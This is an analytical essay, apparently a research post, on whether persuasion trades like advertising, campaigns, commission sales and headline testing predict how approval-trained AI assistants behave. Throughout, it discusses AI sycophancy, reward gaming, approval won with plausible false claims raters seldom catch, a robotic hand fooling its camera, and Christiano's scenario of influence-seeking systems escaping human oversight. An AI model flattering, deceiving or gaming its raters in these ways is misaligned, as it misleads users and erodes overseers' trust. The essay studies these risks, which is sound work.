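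### Influence gained and honesty lost

People who compare AI to these trades often confuse how much the trades influence people with how much honesty they give up to do it. A truthful letter warning that a car's brakes may fail will influence nearly every owner who opens it, while a false claim that a shampoo cures baldness may influence nobody. So a study finding that advertisements barely affect sales doesn't show that advertisers are honest, and a study finding that salesmen are dishonest doesn't show that their dishonesty increases sales.

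Honesty matters more than influence to someone deciding whether to trust an assistant, but influence also affects the forecast. If lies never pleased anyone, training on approval would not teach a model to lie. Measurements of influence therefore give a rough idea of how much approval a model could gain by influencing people.

### Advertising

Television advertising has little influence on what people buy. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) compared the television advertising of 288 large American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks, with each brand's weekly sales in 12,671 shops from 2010 to 2014.

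This kind of effect is hard to measure because companies advertise most when and where people are already inclined to buy. An ice cream maker that advertises in July will sell more that month even if nobody watches the advertisements. The researchers therefore controlled for lasting differences between shops, the season and national trends, and studied the remaining variation in advertising. Much of that variation was close to accidental, because advertisers buy as much as 80 percent of television time well in advance, often in bulk, and the exact week an advertisement reaches a particular city depends partly on which slots are free. As a check, the researchers compared shops on either side of the boundaries between television markets, where similar shoppers saw different amounts of advertising, and found nearly the same results.

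In simplified form, their model of a brand's sales is

$$\ln(\text{sales}) = \beta \ln(1 + A) + \text{effects of price, shop, season and month}$$

where $A$ is the brand's accumulated advertising. Older advertisements count for less, with each week's advertising losing a tenth of its remaining weight every week. The number $\beta$ is approximately the elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent. For the median brand it was 0.014, so a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 percent more. For two thirds of the brands, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

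Such small gains rarely paid for the advertisements. Assuming manufacturers keep 30 percent of the retail price after production costs, the median brand lost 88 cents of every dollar it spent on a typical week's advertising. More than 80 percent of brands lost money on advertising at the margin. Only about a third made more money with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with none, but for most brands this estimate was too uncertain to show whether the schedule made or lost money.

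These results count against the expectation that an industry that depends on its audience's response will become extremely good at producing it. But television advertisers may not have been optimizing for sales. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overstate how well advertising works because they fear losing their jobs if their campaigns prove unprofitable. Companies may also credit advertisements with sales that would have happened anyway. When the researchers left out their corrections for shop, season and time, the median estimated effect was about twice as large. A company that doesn't make such corrections will not learn which advertisements work, however many it runs.

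If that explanation is right, the approval that shaped these campaigns came partly from the managers' employers. A manager who persuades her company that a useless campaign succeeded is also gaming approval, but this harms the company, and the shopper hardly notices. The explanation is tentative because it rests partly on conversations with managers. It also doesn't apply to advertisers who run proper experiments, whose situation is closer to RLHF.

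The study covers established brands on television. Advertisements for a new product might well do more, because people don't yet know what it is.

The study also doesn't measure honesty, so it can't place advertising firmly on the four-degree scale. A typical advertisement for a familiar soft drink probably belongs at the second degree, where presentation changes to please, because it shows attractive people on a beach but the drink itself hasn't changed. Some advertisers make false claims about what they sell, which is the fourth degree, but sales figures don't show how many do.

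### Political campaigns

Campaigns have a clearer goal than brand managers, and they find out on election day whether they reached it. They also seem to change few minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field studies with nine new ones. In most of these, a campaign contacted a random group of American voters by post, by phone or on the doorstep, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters it had not contacted.

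Campaign contact with voters in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier studies was that it persuaded one voter in 800, and they thought the evidence could support at most one in 175. They had less evidence about television and online advertising, but their best guess for its effect was also zero.

Their own studies tested doorstep conversations, the method most likely to work. Canvassers from a large organization asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. In the randomized experiments, canvassers talked to other voters without giving the persuasive message. Both groups later answered long surveys about many topics, so that voters wouldn't connect the questions with the visit. The average effect was again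 zero.

There were exceptions. Contact many months before an election often persuaded voters when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded in studies that measured it again later. Campaigns also influenced people in primaries and ballot measure votes. Kalla and Broockman think this is because neither gives people a party label to follow. Close to a general election, most voters know which party they support and have already heard both sides, so another leaflet has almost no effect.

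The exceptions may be a better guide to assistants than the average effect of zero in general elections. A woman asking how many seats her café needs can't fall back on party loyalty for an answer, and she may not hear anyone argue the other side. People also usually rate an assistant's reply at once, before any effect has had time to fade. The average therefore probably understates how much there is for training on people's immediate reactions to exploit.

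Campaigns also do better when they base their decisions on experiments. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe in a short brief how Working America, a canvassing organization, ran early experiments to find which kinds of voters were open to persuasion, and then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. An assistant wouldn't have to search for persuadable people this way, because it can adapt what it says to whoever is asking.

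Other campaigns test the message itself. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections. More than 500,000 participants each watched either one of 617 campaign videos or an unrelated public service film, such as one about texting while driving, and then answered questions about the candidates. The researchers obtained every experiment of this type that the company had run, so the campaigns couldn't withhold unfavorable results.

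The table shows how many percentage points the videos moved people's stated vote. The last column is the standard deviation of the videos' true effects, with chance variation removed.

| Elections | Average effect of one video | Spread between videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The spread is about half the average effect, so one video is commonly 50 percent more persuasive than an average one. That difference is small for a single viewer but valuable to a campaign with millions of viewers. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that gains one vote for every $200 it spends on untested advertising, or 25,000 votes for $5 million. When the campaign tested several videos first and ran the winner, it gained about 15,000 more. With $1 million, a campaign gained only about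 1,600 votes from testing, on top of 5,000, partly because it could afford less testing. The best strategy was to spend more than a tenth of the media budget on experiments.

These gains depend on the assumption that a video which does 50 percent better in a survey also does 50 percent better in a real election, and nobody has tested this well. If it holds, testing is very valuable to a campaign that already has money. It still doesn't give anyone control over voters, since even in the simulation, $5 million and careful testing gained about 40,000 votes.

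It was also very hard to predict which videos would succeed. The researchers' assistants recorded whether each one was positive or negative, who delivered the message, which emotions it aimed at, whether it contained facts and how slick it looked. Almost nothing predicted success from one set of elections to the next. Pushiness came closest. Pushier videos went with a more favourable view of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but not reliably with more votes.

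Testing can find what moves people without revealing why, so developers training an assistant can't simply list the bad techniques in advance and prohibit them. RLHF has a similar difficulty because raters record which reply they prefer, but often not why.

None of these studies checked whether the messages were true. The canvassers' script looks like the second degree of gaming, because it presents the candidate through whichever issue the voter has just named. It would reach the third if the canvasser left out something in the candidate's record that the voter would want to know. Political campaigns do deceive people at times, but this evidence can't show how often, or whether testing makes deception more common.

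### Selling on commission

Research on salespeople bears more directly on honesty. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) report a series of field experiments on the quality of advice from life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions. These products were also "strictly dominated", meaning that the customer could have had something clearly better, such as a policy that paid the same in every circumstance but cost less.

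This is at least the third degree of gaming, since the customer leaves with a worse product because the agent profits from selling it. It becomes the fourth if the agent tells her, or lets her believe, that the policy is the best one for her. It would be hard to sell many dominated policies without doing so.

The agents also catered to the beliefs of poorly informed customers, even when those beliefs were wrong. Of the persuasion industries' habits, this is the closest to what researchers call sycophancy in language models. Correcting a customer takes time, may annoy her and could lose the sale, so the agent has an incentive to agree with her. An AI assistant that answers "good thinking" to a mistaken idea about tax does the same thing for a similar reward.

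When regulators began requiring agents to disclose their commission on one product, agents responded by recommending other high-commission products that the rule didn't cover, according to Anagol and colleagues. Customers' needs presumably hadn't changed, so the agents' incentives probably explain the new recommendations. Narrow remedies could fail in a similar way in AI training. If a developer penalizes obvious compliments, training might produce less obvious forms of agreement instead, such as leaving out an objection.

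The findings come from one country's insurance market, where many customers may have known little about the products. But they are the strongest evidence for treating persuasive occupations as a precedent for AI, because they concern advice. An insurance agent does the same job as an AI assistant asked which policy to buy, and he does it badly because of how he is paid.

American financial advisers are a less extreme case. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. At some of the largest firms, the figure was above 15 percent. About a third of the advisers with records had offended more than once. In an earlier version of the paper, based on all American advisers from 2005 to 2015, they reported that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

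The studies behind "seven percent" and "overwhelmingly" count different things. A misconduct record shows that someone noticed a problem and pursued it. An adviser who sells a legal but needlessly expensive fund may never get one, and many of his customers won't realize they could have done better. The Indian experiments counted the bad advice itself. So most advisers in a market could give up some substance for commission while only a minority ever do anything that leads to a formal complaint. The two studies can't confirm this pattern because they cover different countries and products, but a forecast for assistants should allow for it, with the third degree common and the fourth much rarer.

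The 7 percent is also a share of advisers, so an adviser with one offence in twenty years counts the same as one who misleads a customer every week. An assistant's failure rate is usually a share of conversations, and converting between the two would require knowing how often each adviser offends.

Egan and colleagues found misconduct concentrated at firms that serve retail customers, and in counties with low education, older populations and high incomes. They argue that some firms in effect specialize in misconduct and cater to unsophisticated customers, while others use a clean reputation to attract more knowledgeable ones. A forecast based on financial advisers as a class therefore averages over firms that behave very differently.

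About half of financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry. Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, note that advisers plan the finances of roughly half of American households, although a 2018 survey found that consumers trusted financial services less than any other sector. People who need advice may take it from someone they don't fully trust because they would otherwise have none. Some users of AI assistants are probably in the same position.

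### Headlines and social media feeds

Entertainment and online media come closest to RLHF in method, because publishers can compare versions of the same item on random groups of people. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analyzes such tests from Upworthy, a website known for emotional headlines. The tests covered about 105,000 variations, which readers saw more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and positive words lowered it.

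This is another small effect. Readers clicked on roughly 154 of every 10,000 headlines they saw, and one more negative word would raise that to about 158. The difference hardly matters for a single headline, but a website that always publishes the version with the most clicks will gradually fill up with gloomier headlines, even if no editor intends it. Repeated selection can turn a slight preference among readers into an obvious house style. AI assistants may have acquired some of their mannerisms in the same way.

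A negative headline can be honest, since plenty of news is bad. When a website changes only the headline, the story stays the same, so this is normally the second degree of gaming. It becomes deception if the headline promises something the story doesn't contain, because the reader then clicks for a false reason. The test counts the click either way and doesn't measure the reader's disappointment.

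In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared what people click on with what they say they want. They studied the feed on Twitter, now called X, where an algorithm ranked posts by how likely each user was to engage with them, for example by liking or sharing. They compared the posts it selected with those the same users would have seen in a feed with the newest posts first.

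The algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards the political side they opposed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. So the feed got more reactions and gave people less of what they said they wanted, which is the third degree of gaming. The ranking didn't require anyone to lie to users, though the people who wrote the posts may have lied.

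The researchers then considered a feed ranked by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views.

That result is especially relevant to RLHF, because asking raters which reply they prefer is more like the survey than the feed. If assistants follow this pattern, training on stated preferences should protect users from outrage but not from sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with them too readily. A company that also trained its assistant to keep people talking, or to bring them back the next day, would add the feed's incentives to the survey's.

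### Is a sale the same as approval?

A person rating an assistant has the whole reply in front of her, so she can judge the help she received. Purchases, votes and clicks aren't judgements of that kind. The buyer of an oven hasn't cooked in it yet, and a reader clicks on a headline before reading the story and may regret it. A voter may dislike the candidate she votes for but dislike the other one more. If this difference is important, we can learn little about assistants from salespeople and campaigns, and patients who rate a year of care are a better comparison.

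The objection is strongest against headlines. A reader who had to finish the story before voting on it would penalize a misleading headline. An assistant's rater can do something similar when, for example, a response promises ten restaurants and lists only six.

The comparison with entertainment works less well for advice. A café owner who asks an AI for advice gives her thumbs up before she can know whether the advice was right, much as an insurance customer buys a policy based on a belief she can't yet check. The thumbs up and the purchase both reward whoever made the advice sound good.

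A rater also has less reason than a buyer to resist a pleasant falsehood, because the buyer stands to lose money. This suggests that it could be easier to game a rating than to make a sale.

Hewitt and colleagues' study of campaign videos offers some support for this. When people answered questions straight after watching, a video shifted their answers by a point or two. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the published corrections to the study, repeats its estimate that effects in these surveys are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. This is partly because survey participants watch the video they are given, while television viewers can leave the room, and partly because effects fade before election day. The approval that RLHF collects is much more like a survey answer than a vote, so the small effects of advertising on sales and elections are weak evidence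 that approval training will find little to exploit.

Unlike a salesperson, an assistant trained only on approval has no product to sell, and this difference favours the assistant. A company could give it something to sell, by funding its recommendations with advertising or by training it to promote the company's products, and the comparison with sales would then be almost literal. Otherwise, the assistant is rewarded only for approval, and there is no reason to expect it to push every user towards the same decision.

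### What these trades predict for the café

An assistant therefore has less reason than the equipment salesman to praise every plan. The insurance agents' habit of agreeing with customers who were wrong is the part of selling most likely to carry over to an assistant.

Suppose the café owner tells the assistant she is confident that twelve seats are enough. If the assistant behaves like those agents, it will find reasons to agree, and might mention takeaway coffee, quick turnover and the charm of a small room. Her brother thinks the whole idea is foolish. If he describes the same plan and asks whether he is right to worry, the same assistant will tell him that twelve seats can't possibly serve 300 customers a day. Both get a fluent, sympathetic answer that they have good reason to rate highly.

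A tutor would also adjust his tone to the person. He might be gentler with the owner than with her brother, but he would give both roughly the same verdict on the seats. The service and persuasion precedents predict clearly different replies to requests like this one, and a researcher could test these predictions by sending an assistant the same plan many times and changing only the asker's hopes.

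## The case that no human occupation is a reliable guide

People can choose an occupation that fits their existing opinion of AI assistants, such as doctors if they trust the assistants or insurance agents if they don't, and then present that opinion as a lesson from experience.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes over which past events a new one should be grouped with. He and the economist Robin Hanson had disagreed about what would happen if an AI began to improve itself. Hanson grouped that event with the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which made growth much faster, and predicted that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well group it with the origin of life and expect something far more drastic. Another writer grouped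 it with failed prophecies of a new world and expected nothing to happen. Whichever of them turned out to be right could say afterwards that the events he chose had obviously been the most similar.

Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are sometimes the best guide. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They also reported finishing earlier essays one day before the deadline, so that figure would have been a better prediction than their plans. Yudkowsky argued that predicting from past essays works because the next essay resembles them at least as much as they resemble one another. When a new case differs more from past cases than they differ from one another, he preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

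Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that he had never tried to end the argument, and that the real issue was which abstractions have a good record. Reasoning about causes also relies on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", which may leave out something important. Anyone who rejects the comparison with doctors because assistants "optimize approval" is relying on an abstraction too, and runs the same risk.

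Loose vocabulary can make a weak comparison look stronger. People now use "outside view" to mean reference class forecasting, extending a trend, deferring to experts, or feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. Some forecasters have therefore proposed dropping the term. A person who has to say "reference class" instead can expect to be asked which class they mean and why they chose it.

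Analogies mislead when people mistake them for models of how AI works. Some people who worry about AI compare it to a chimpanzee raised by humans, which may be charming when young and maul its owner as an adult. A golden retriever is also raised by humans, and it suggests the opposite conclusion. The chimpanzee shows that good early behaviour doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, but not how likely the change is. The equipment salesman likewise shows that working for someone's approval can lead to lying, but not how often an AI assistant will lie.

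### Applying the condition to assistants

An American family doctor and an Indian life insurance agent differ in training, pay and what they owe the person in front of them. But both see a limited number of people a day, remember the ones who came back to complain, and would suffer if their town stopped trusting them. An assistant trained with RLHF may talk to millions of people, usually doesn't learn how its advice turned out, and has no income to lose. The doctor and the agent are more like each other than either is like the assistant, so comparing the assistant to either one fails Yudkowsky's condition.

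Some differences between people and assistants, such as an assistant's lack of hands, probably don't affect gaming of human approval. But remembering complaints and fearing for one's reputation plausibly do affect how far a worker will go to please, and the assistant lies outside the human range on both.

The failure of the comparison with human occupations matters most when estimating how often AI assistants will fail. Neither the extra spending of the satisfied patients in Fenton's study nor the share of financial advisers with misconduct records provides that rate. The human cases can still suggest which failures to look for.

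Studies of human occupations are also better evidence about raters than about workers. The students in Milan who gave lower ratings to demanding teachers are not very different from the people who rate chatbots, and many chatbot users are students. Findings about what people reward therefore apply to AI much better than findings about what a doctor or salesman will do to earn the reward, because the assistant replaces the worker while the raters are still human.

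### Agents more capable than the people they serve

Many forecasts concern future assistants that know and can do much more than their users. Economists have long studied a related problem, in which a person (the principal) pays someone else (the agent) to do a job that the principal can't fully observe. The agent can exploit this by working less hard or serving his own interests, and economists call his extra gain an agency rent. If cleverer agents serve their principals at least as well as less clever ones, human occupations could remain a reasonable guide even to very capable AI.

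In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines wanting Bob to vote for Alice. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants is much harder to learn by trial and error, because nobody can quickly measure success. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen this gap by testing a huge number of strategies against goals that are easy to measure. One of his examples is improving the life satisfaction people report instead of helping them live well, which is close to approval gaming. People would notice such problems and correct the measures for a while, until the systems became too complex for them to follow.

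Christiano also warns of a more dramatic danger, that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training because pleasing their trainers is a good way to gain influence, and testing them for niceness would reward those that seemed nice. He finds this very plausible but says he doesn't know how often it would happen.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this doesn't fit the economics of paid agents. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, results that depend heavily on luck, and easy coordination among agents. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king would be better off choosing stupid people to run his kingdom.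 He thinks people who expect AI to be different need to argue for it.

*And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019) compares Hanson's example of a king with real child rulers. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England but took his throne. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents whom courts and rivals can punish. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions being able to catch and punish a powerful AI, which Armstrong thinks we can't count on.

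A list of deposed child rulers is also a selective sample. One reader pointed out that the useful comparison is between how often advisers depose child rulers and how often they depose adult ones. If the rates are similar, a wide gap in ability may not make betrayal more likely. Neither Armstrong nor the reader gave the rates.

Principal-agent research gives Hanson less support than he suggests. A model in which every agent is perfectly rational can't show what happens when agents become smarter. When economists let the two sides differ in ability, they usually make the principal more capable, as when a company writes a contract that exploits its customers' mistakes. Researchers who searched extensively and asked specialists in contract theory found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Changing an assumption about the task or what the principal can see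 may also change a model's conclusion, so there is no general figure for how much agents take.

Most of these models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The people who trained the robotic hand evidently didn't foresee that it could move in front of the camera, so a standard model would have excluded the problem by assumption. Economists have built a few models in which the agent can do something the principal didn't foresee, but they are little help in estimating how likely that is. They mostly show that a principal can be hurt by a harmful trick it didn't foresee, which follows almost directly from the models' assumptions.

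The lack of a result isn't evidence for Christiano's view either. His scenario explains how approval could become a worse guide as AI improves, but he doesn't measure how fast that would happen. The scenario also doesn't require each user to be worse off from the start, since he expects people to keep getting richer for a while. The exchange doesn't settle the effect of capability, so it is a guess that a very capable assistant will behave like a very capable doctor.

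### When AI beats the professionals

Researchers have directly compared AI with skilled humans on one ability, persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several commercial AI models, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

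The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

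| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance, and they still trailed by 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, the best individual human estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

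In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

These results show that AI can be more persuasive in a text conversation than the best human persuaders. They also make it less reassuring that campaigns change few minds, since that might partly reflect the limits of human persuaders. But the effect sizes in the table come from ratings people made minutes after a conversation they were paid to have, and the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations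 had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary assistant tries to. They also didn't test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better than debaters. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so a family doctor who writes to her own patients might still have an advantage.

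The AI probably led because it wrote more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of factual claims in a typical conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also felt less well understood and enjoyed the conversation less, so the long replies had been winning approval as well as agreement.

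Not all of those claims were true. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. An AI could therefore gain approval by adding plausible false claims, and raters would seldom punish it. A salesman can do this too, but he runs out of claims much sooner.

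### The employee who agrees with the boss

Another possible precedent is the subordinate evaluated by a boss. Like many users, a boss often already has an opinion. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed why this can lead a subordinate to agree even with a boss who would rather hear the truth.

Suppose a boss pays an employee to estimate how many customers a new shop will attract. She can't see how carefully he works, and the true number won't be known for a year, but she can compare his answer with her own impression. If both have looked carefully at the same facts, their answers should be close, so agreement is a sign of effort and she rewards it. The employee then earns most by predicting what she thinks rather than how many customers will come.

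In a simplified version, with independent errors and a reward for being close to her view, his best answer is

$$\text{answer} = (1-w)\times\text{what he found} + w\times\text{what he has heard of her view}$$

$$w = \frac{V_{\text{his}} + V_{\text{hers}}}{V_{\text{his}} + V_{\text{hers}} + V_{\text{hearsay}}}$$

where each $V$ is the variance, a measure of the typical size of an error: in his research, in her impression, and in what he has heard about her impression. If all three are equal, $w$ is two thirds. An employee who found evidence for 100 customers a day and heard that she expects 200 will report about 167. If he knows her view exactly, $V_{\text{hearsay}}$ is zero, $w$ is one, and he simply repeats it to her.

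Users often state their view in the question, so the assistant doesn't have to guess it. A café owner might say, for example, that she is sure twelve seats are enough. This can lead to sycophancy even if she doesn't enjoy flattery, because she may sincerely want a good analysis and take agreement as a sign that she has received one.

In Prendergast's model, a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. For AI assistants, that would mean training less on approval and accepting less helpful replies. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can, at least in theory, secure both effort and honesty, so firms need not choose between them.

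Competition doesn't necessarily prevent excessive agreement. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins model employees whom a firm ranks against each other, and find that this too can lead them to agree excessively with preconceived ideas. RLHF usually ranks replies as well. If a user prefers the reply closer to her own opinion, asking her to compare two replies will still favour agreement.

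Firms keep using subjective judgement because the alternatives also have problems. Prendergast (1999) explains that workers paid for certain tasks neglect the unpaid ones, so firms tend not to tie pay to explicit measures in complex jobs. AI developers have a similar difficulty, because a program can't easily check advice about leaving a job to open a café.

These models are theoretical and don't measure how many employees flatter their bosses or by how much. They fit one failure of AI assistants very closely, but "subordinate" is hardly an occupation, since junior doctors and junior salesmen both have bosses. The pressure to agree comes from being judged by someone who already has an opinion and can't check the answer, and that can happen in almost any job.

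### Combining classes or comparing features

A forecaster who rejects every reference class, including doctors, salesmen and subordinates, may have only intuition left. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to avoid relying on intuition alone when estimating a very different risk, that AI more capable than humans will cause human extinction by 2070. He collected several reference classes, including species that met a more intelligent species, earlier inventions that looked threatening, and consumer products with serious defects. He then weighted them by how informative he thought each one was.

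The classes gave very different estimates. Humans may have helped to wipe out about two thirds of the groups of large animals they encountered, while the estimates for other feared causes of human extinction, such as asteroids, were all below 0.1% over fifty years. Combining the classes in different ways gave answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Freitas-Groff doesn't think reference class tennis makes the exercise worthless, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread shows which comparison a forecast depends on. In his case, the more people rely on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. The same exercise for approval would show that anyone who expects frequent deception has to give a lot of weight to insurance agents. But he admits the weights are judgement calls, and a more than thousandfold range doesn't rule out much. An average would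 also hide the disagreement that matters to the café owner, which is whether the AI would warn her, as the tutor would, or say nothing, like the salesman.

Comparing cases by the features that cause gaming may be better than comparing them by job title. A forecaster would list the features of an assistant's situation, find a human case that shares each one, and use only the findings that depend on that feature. This approach still uses human evidence but follows Yudkowsky's advice to reason about causes.

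| Feature of the situation | Human case that shares it | What it suggests for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The rater has already revealed her opinion | An employee reporting to a boss | It agrees too readily |
| Good help is unpleasant now and useful later | A professor who teaches for later courses | It makes things too easy |
| The worker profits from one particular answer | An insurance agent on commission | It steers users if its developer gives it something to sell |
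| The worker can make far more claims than the rater can check | None of the occupations compared so far | Human cases give no estimate |

Choosing the features also takes judgement, so people who disagree can each pick the ones that support their side, as they can with occupations. Features may interact, too. An employee who agrees with his boss about a sales forecast may stop agreeing when a wrong answer could kill someone, and a table that treats each feature separately won't show this.

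The advantage is that researchers can test a claim about a feature by changing only that feature. Hackenburg and colleagues came close when they made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. They changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't separate their effects, but it ties the AI's lead to something more specific than being a machine. Researchers could test the effect of the boss's opinion by sending an assistant the same café plan with different hopes attached. If the warning about the seats depends on those hopes, calling the assistant a tutor or a salesman makes little difference.

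## How directly each occupation and each training method optimizes approval

Jobs differ in how strongly they reward pleasing people. A doctor with poor ratings usually keeps her job and most of her pay, while a salesman on commission who sells nothing earns nothing. If the strength of this reward determines how far workers go to please, the best precedent for an AI assistant is a job that rewards approval about as strongly as the assistant's training does.

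The pressure to win approval depends on how much of the reward comes from approval, how many alternatives compete for each choice, and how soon feedback arrives. In the table, only the RLHF row uses published training settings. The other rows are rough judgements about how these jobs usually work, which varies a great deal between employers.

| | Reward that depends on approval | Alternatives per choice | Delay before feedback |
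|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Usually a small part | One treatment per patient | Weeks to a year |
| Lecturer | Usually a small part | One version of a course at a time | About a term |
| Salesperson on commission | Most of it, through sales | One pitch per customer | Minutes to days |
| Headline tester | All of it, for the headline | Around four | Hours |
| Model in RLHF | Anything from a small part to all | 2 to 16 | Seconds |

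The figure of four comes from the experiments on campaign videos, which covered about four videos each. Headline tests are probably about the same size.

An editor who tests headlines may earn the same salary however many clicks they get, but keeps only the headlines that get clicks. RLHF similarly reinforces replies that people approve of, but it has no equivalent of the editor's salary, a reward that doesn't depend on approval.

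*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. The model wrote 16 replies to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. In the second of two rounds of reinforcement learning, scores for general helpfulness and safety counted only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, and even then the company combined them with automatic checks on mathematics, code and logic. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons, which another AI model had judged instead of people.

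Training differs from headline testing more in repetition than in the number of alternatives, which is sixteen compared with a headline tester's four. Each step in the first round used 512 replies, and if the second round did the same, the last 400 steps used about 205,000. A salesman making ten pitches every day would need 56 years to make that many.

### More selection need not lower quality

An example shows what selection does by itself. Suppose a reply's approval equals its quality plus how pleasing it is. Suppose also that, across the replies an assistant might give, these two values are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Approval then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

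In best-of-$n$ sampling, a developer generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest approval. If approval is normally distributed, the best of 4 replies is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. With a standard deviation of 1.41, those are gains in approval of 1.46 and 4.58. Generating 250 times as many replies therefore only about triples the gain.

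To find how much of the gain is quality, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With averages of zero, it becomes

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{approval} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of pleasing}}$$

Both variances are 1, so half the gain in approval is a gain in quality: 0.73 for the best of 4 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. The gap between approval and quality grows by the same amount. Someone who mistook approval for quality would therefore overestimate the best of 1,000 by more than the best of 4, but would still get a better reply. In this example, even someone worried about gaming should prefer choosing from more replies.

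Quality makes up half of the gain because the two variances are equal. If an assistant's replies vary more in charm than in quality, with variances of 4 and 1, quality makes up only a fifth of the gain and charm the rest. Choosing the most approved of 1,000 replies then raises approval by 7.25 and quality by 1.45.

### Effort that moves from quality to pleasing

A reply can be both excellent and charming, but a worker with limited time may have to choose between the two. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991 with their multitask model, in which an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others, and effort on one task makes effort on another harder. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. One of their examples was teachers paid by test scores, who might neglect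 their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

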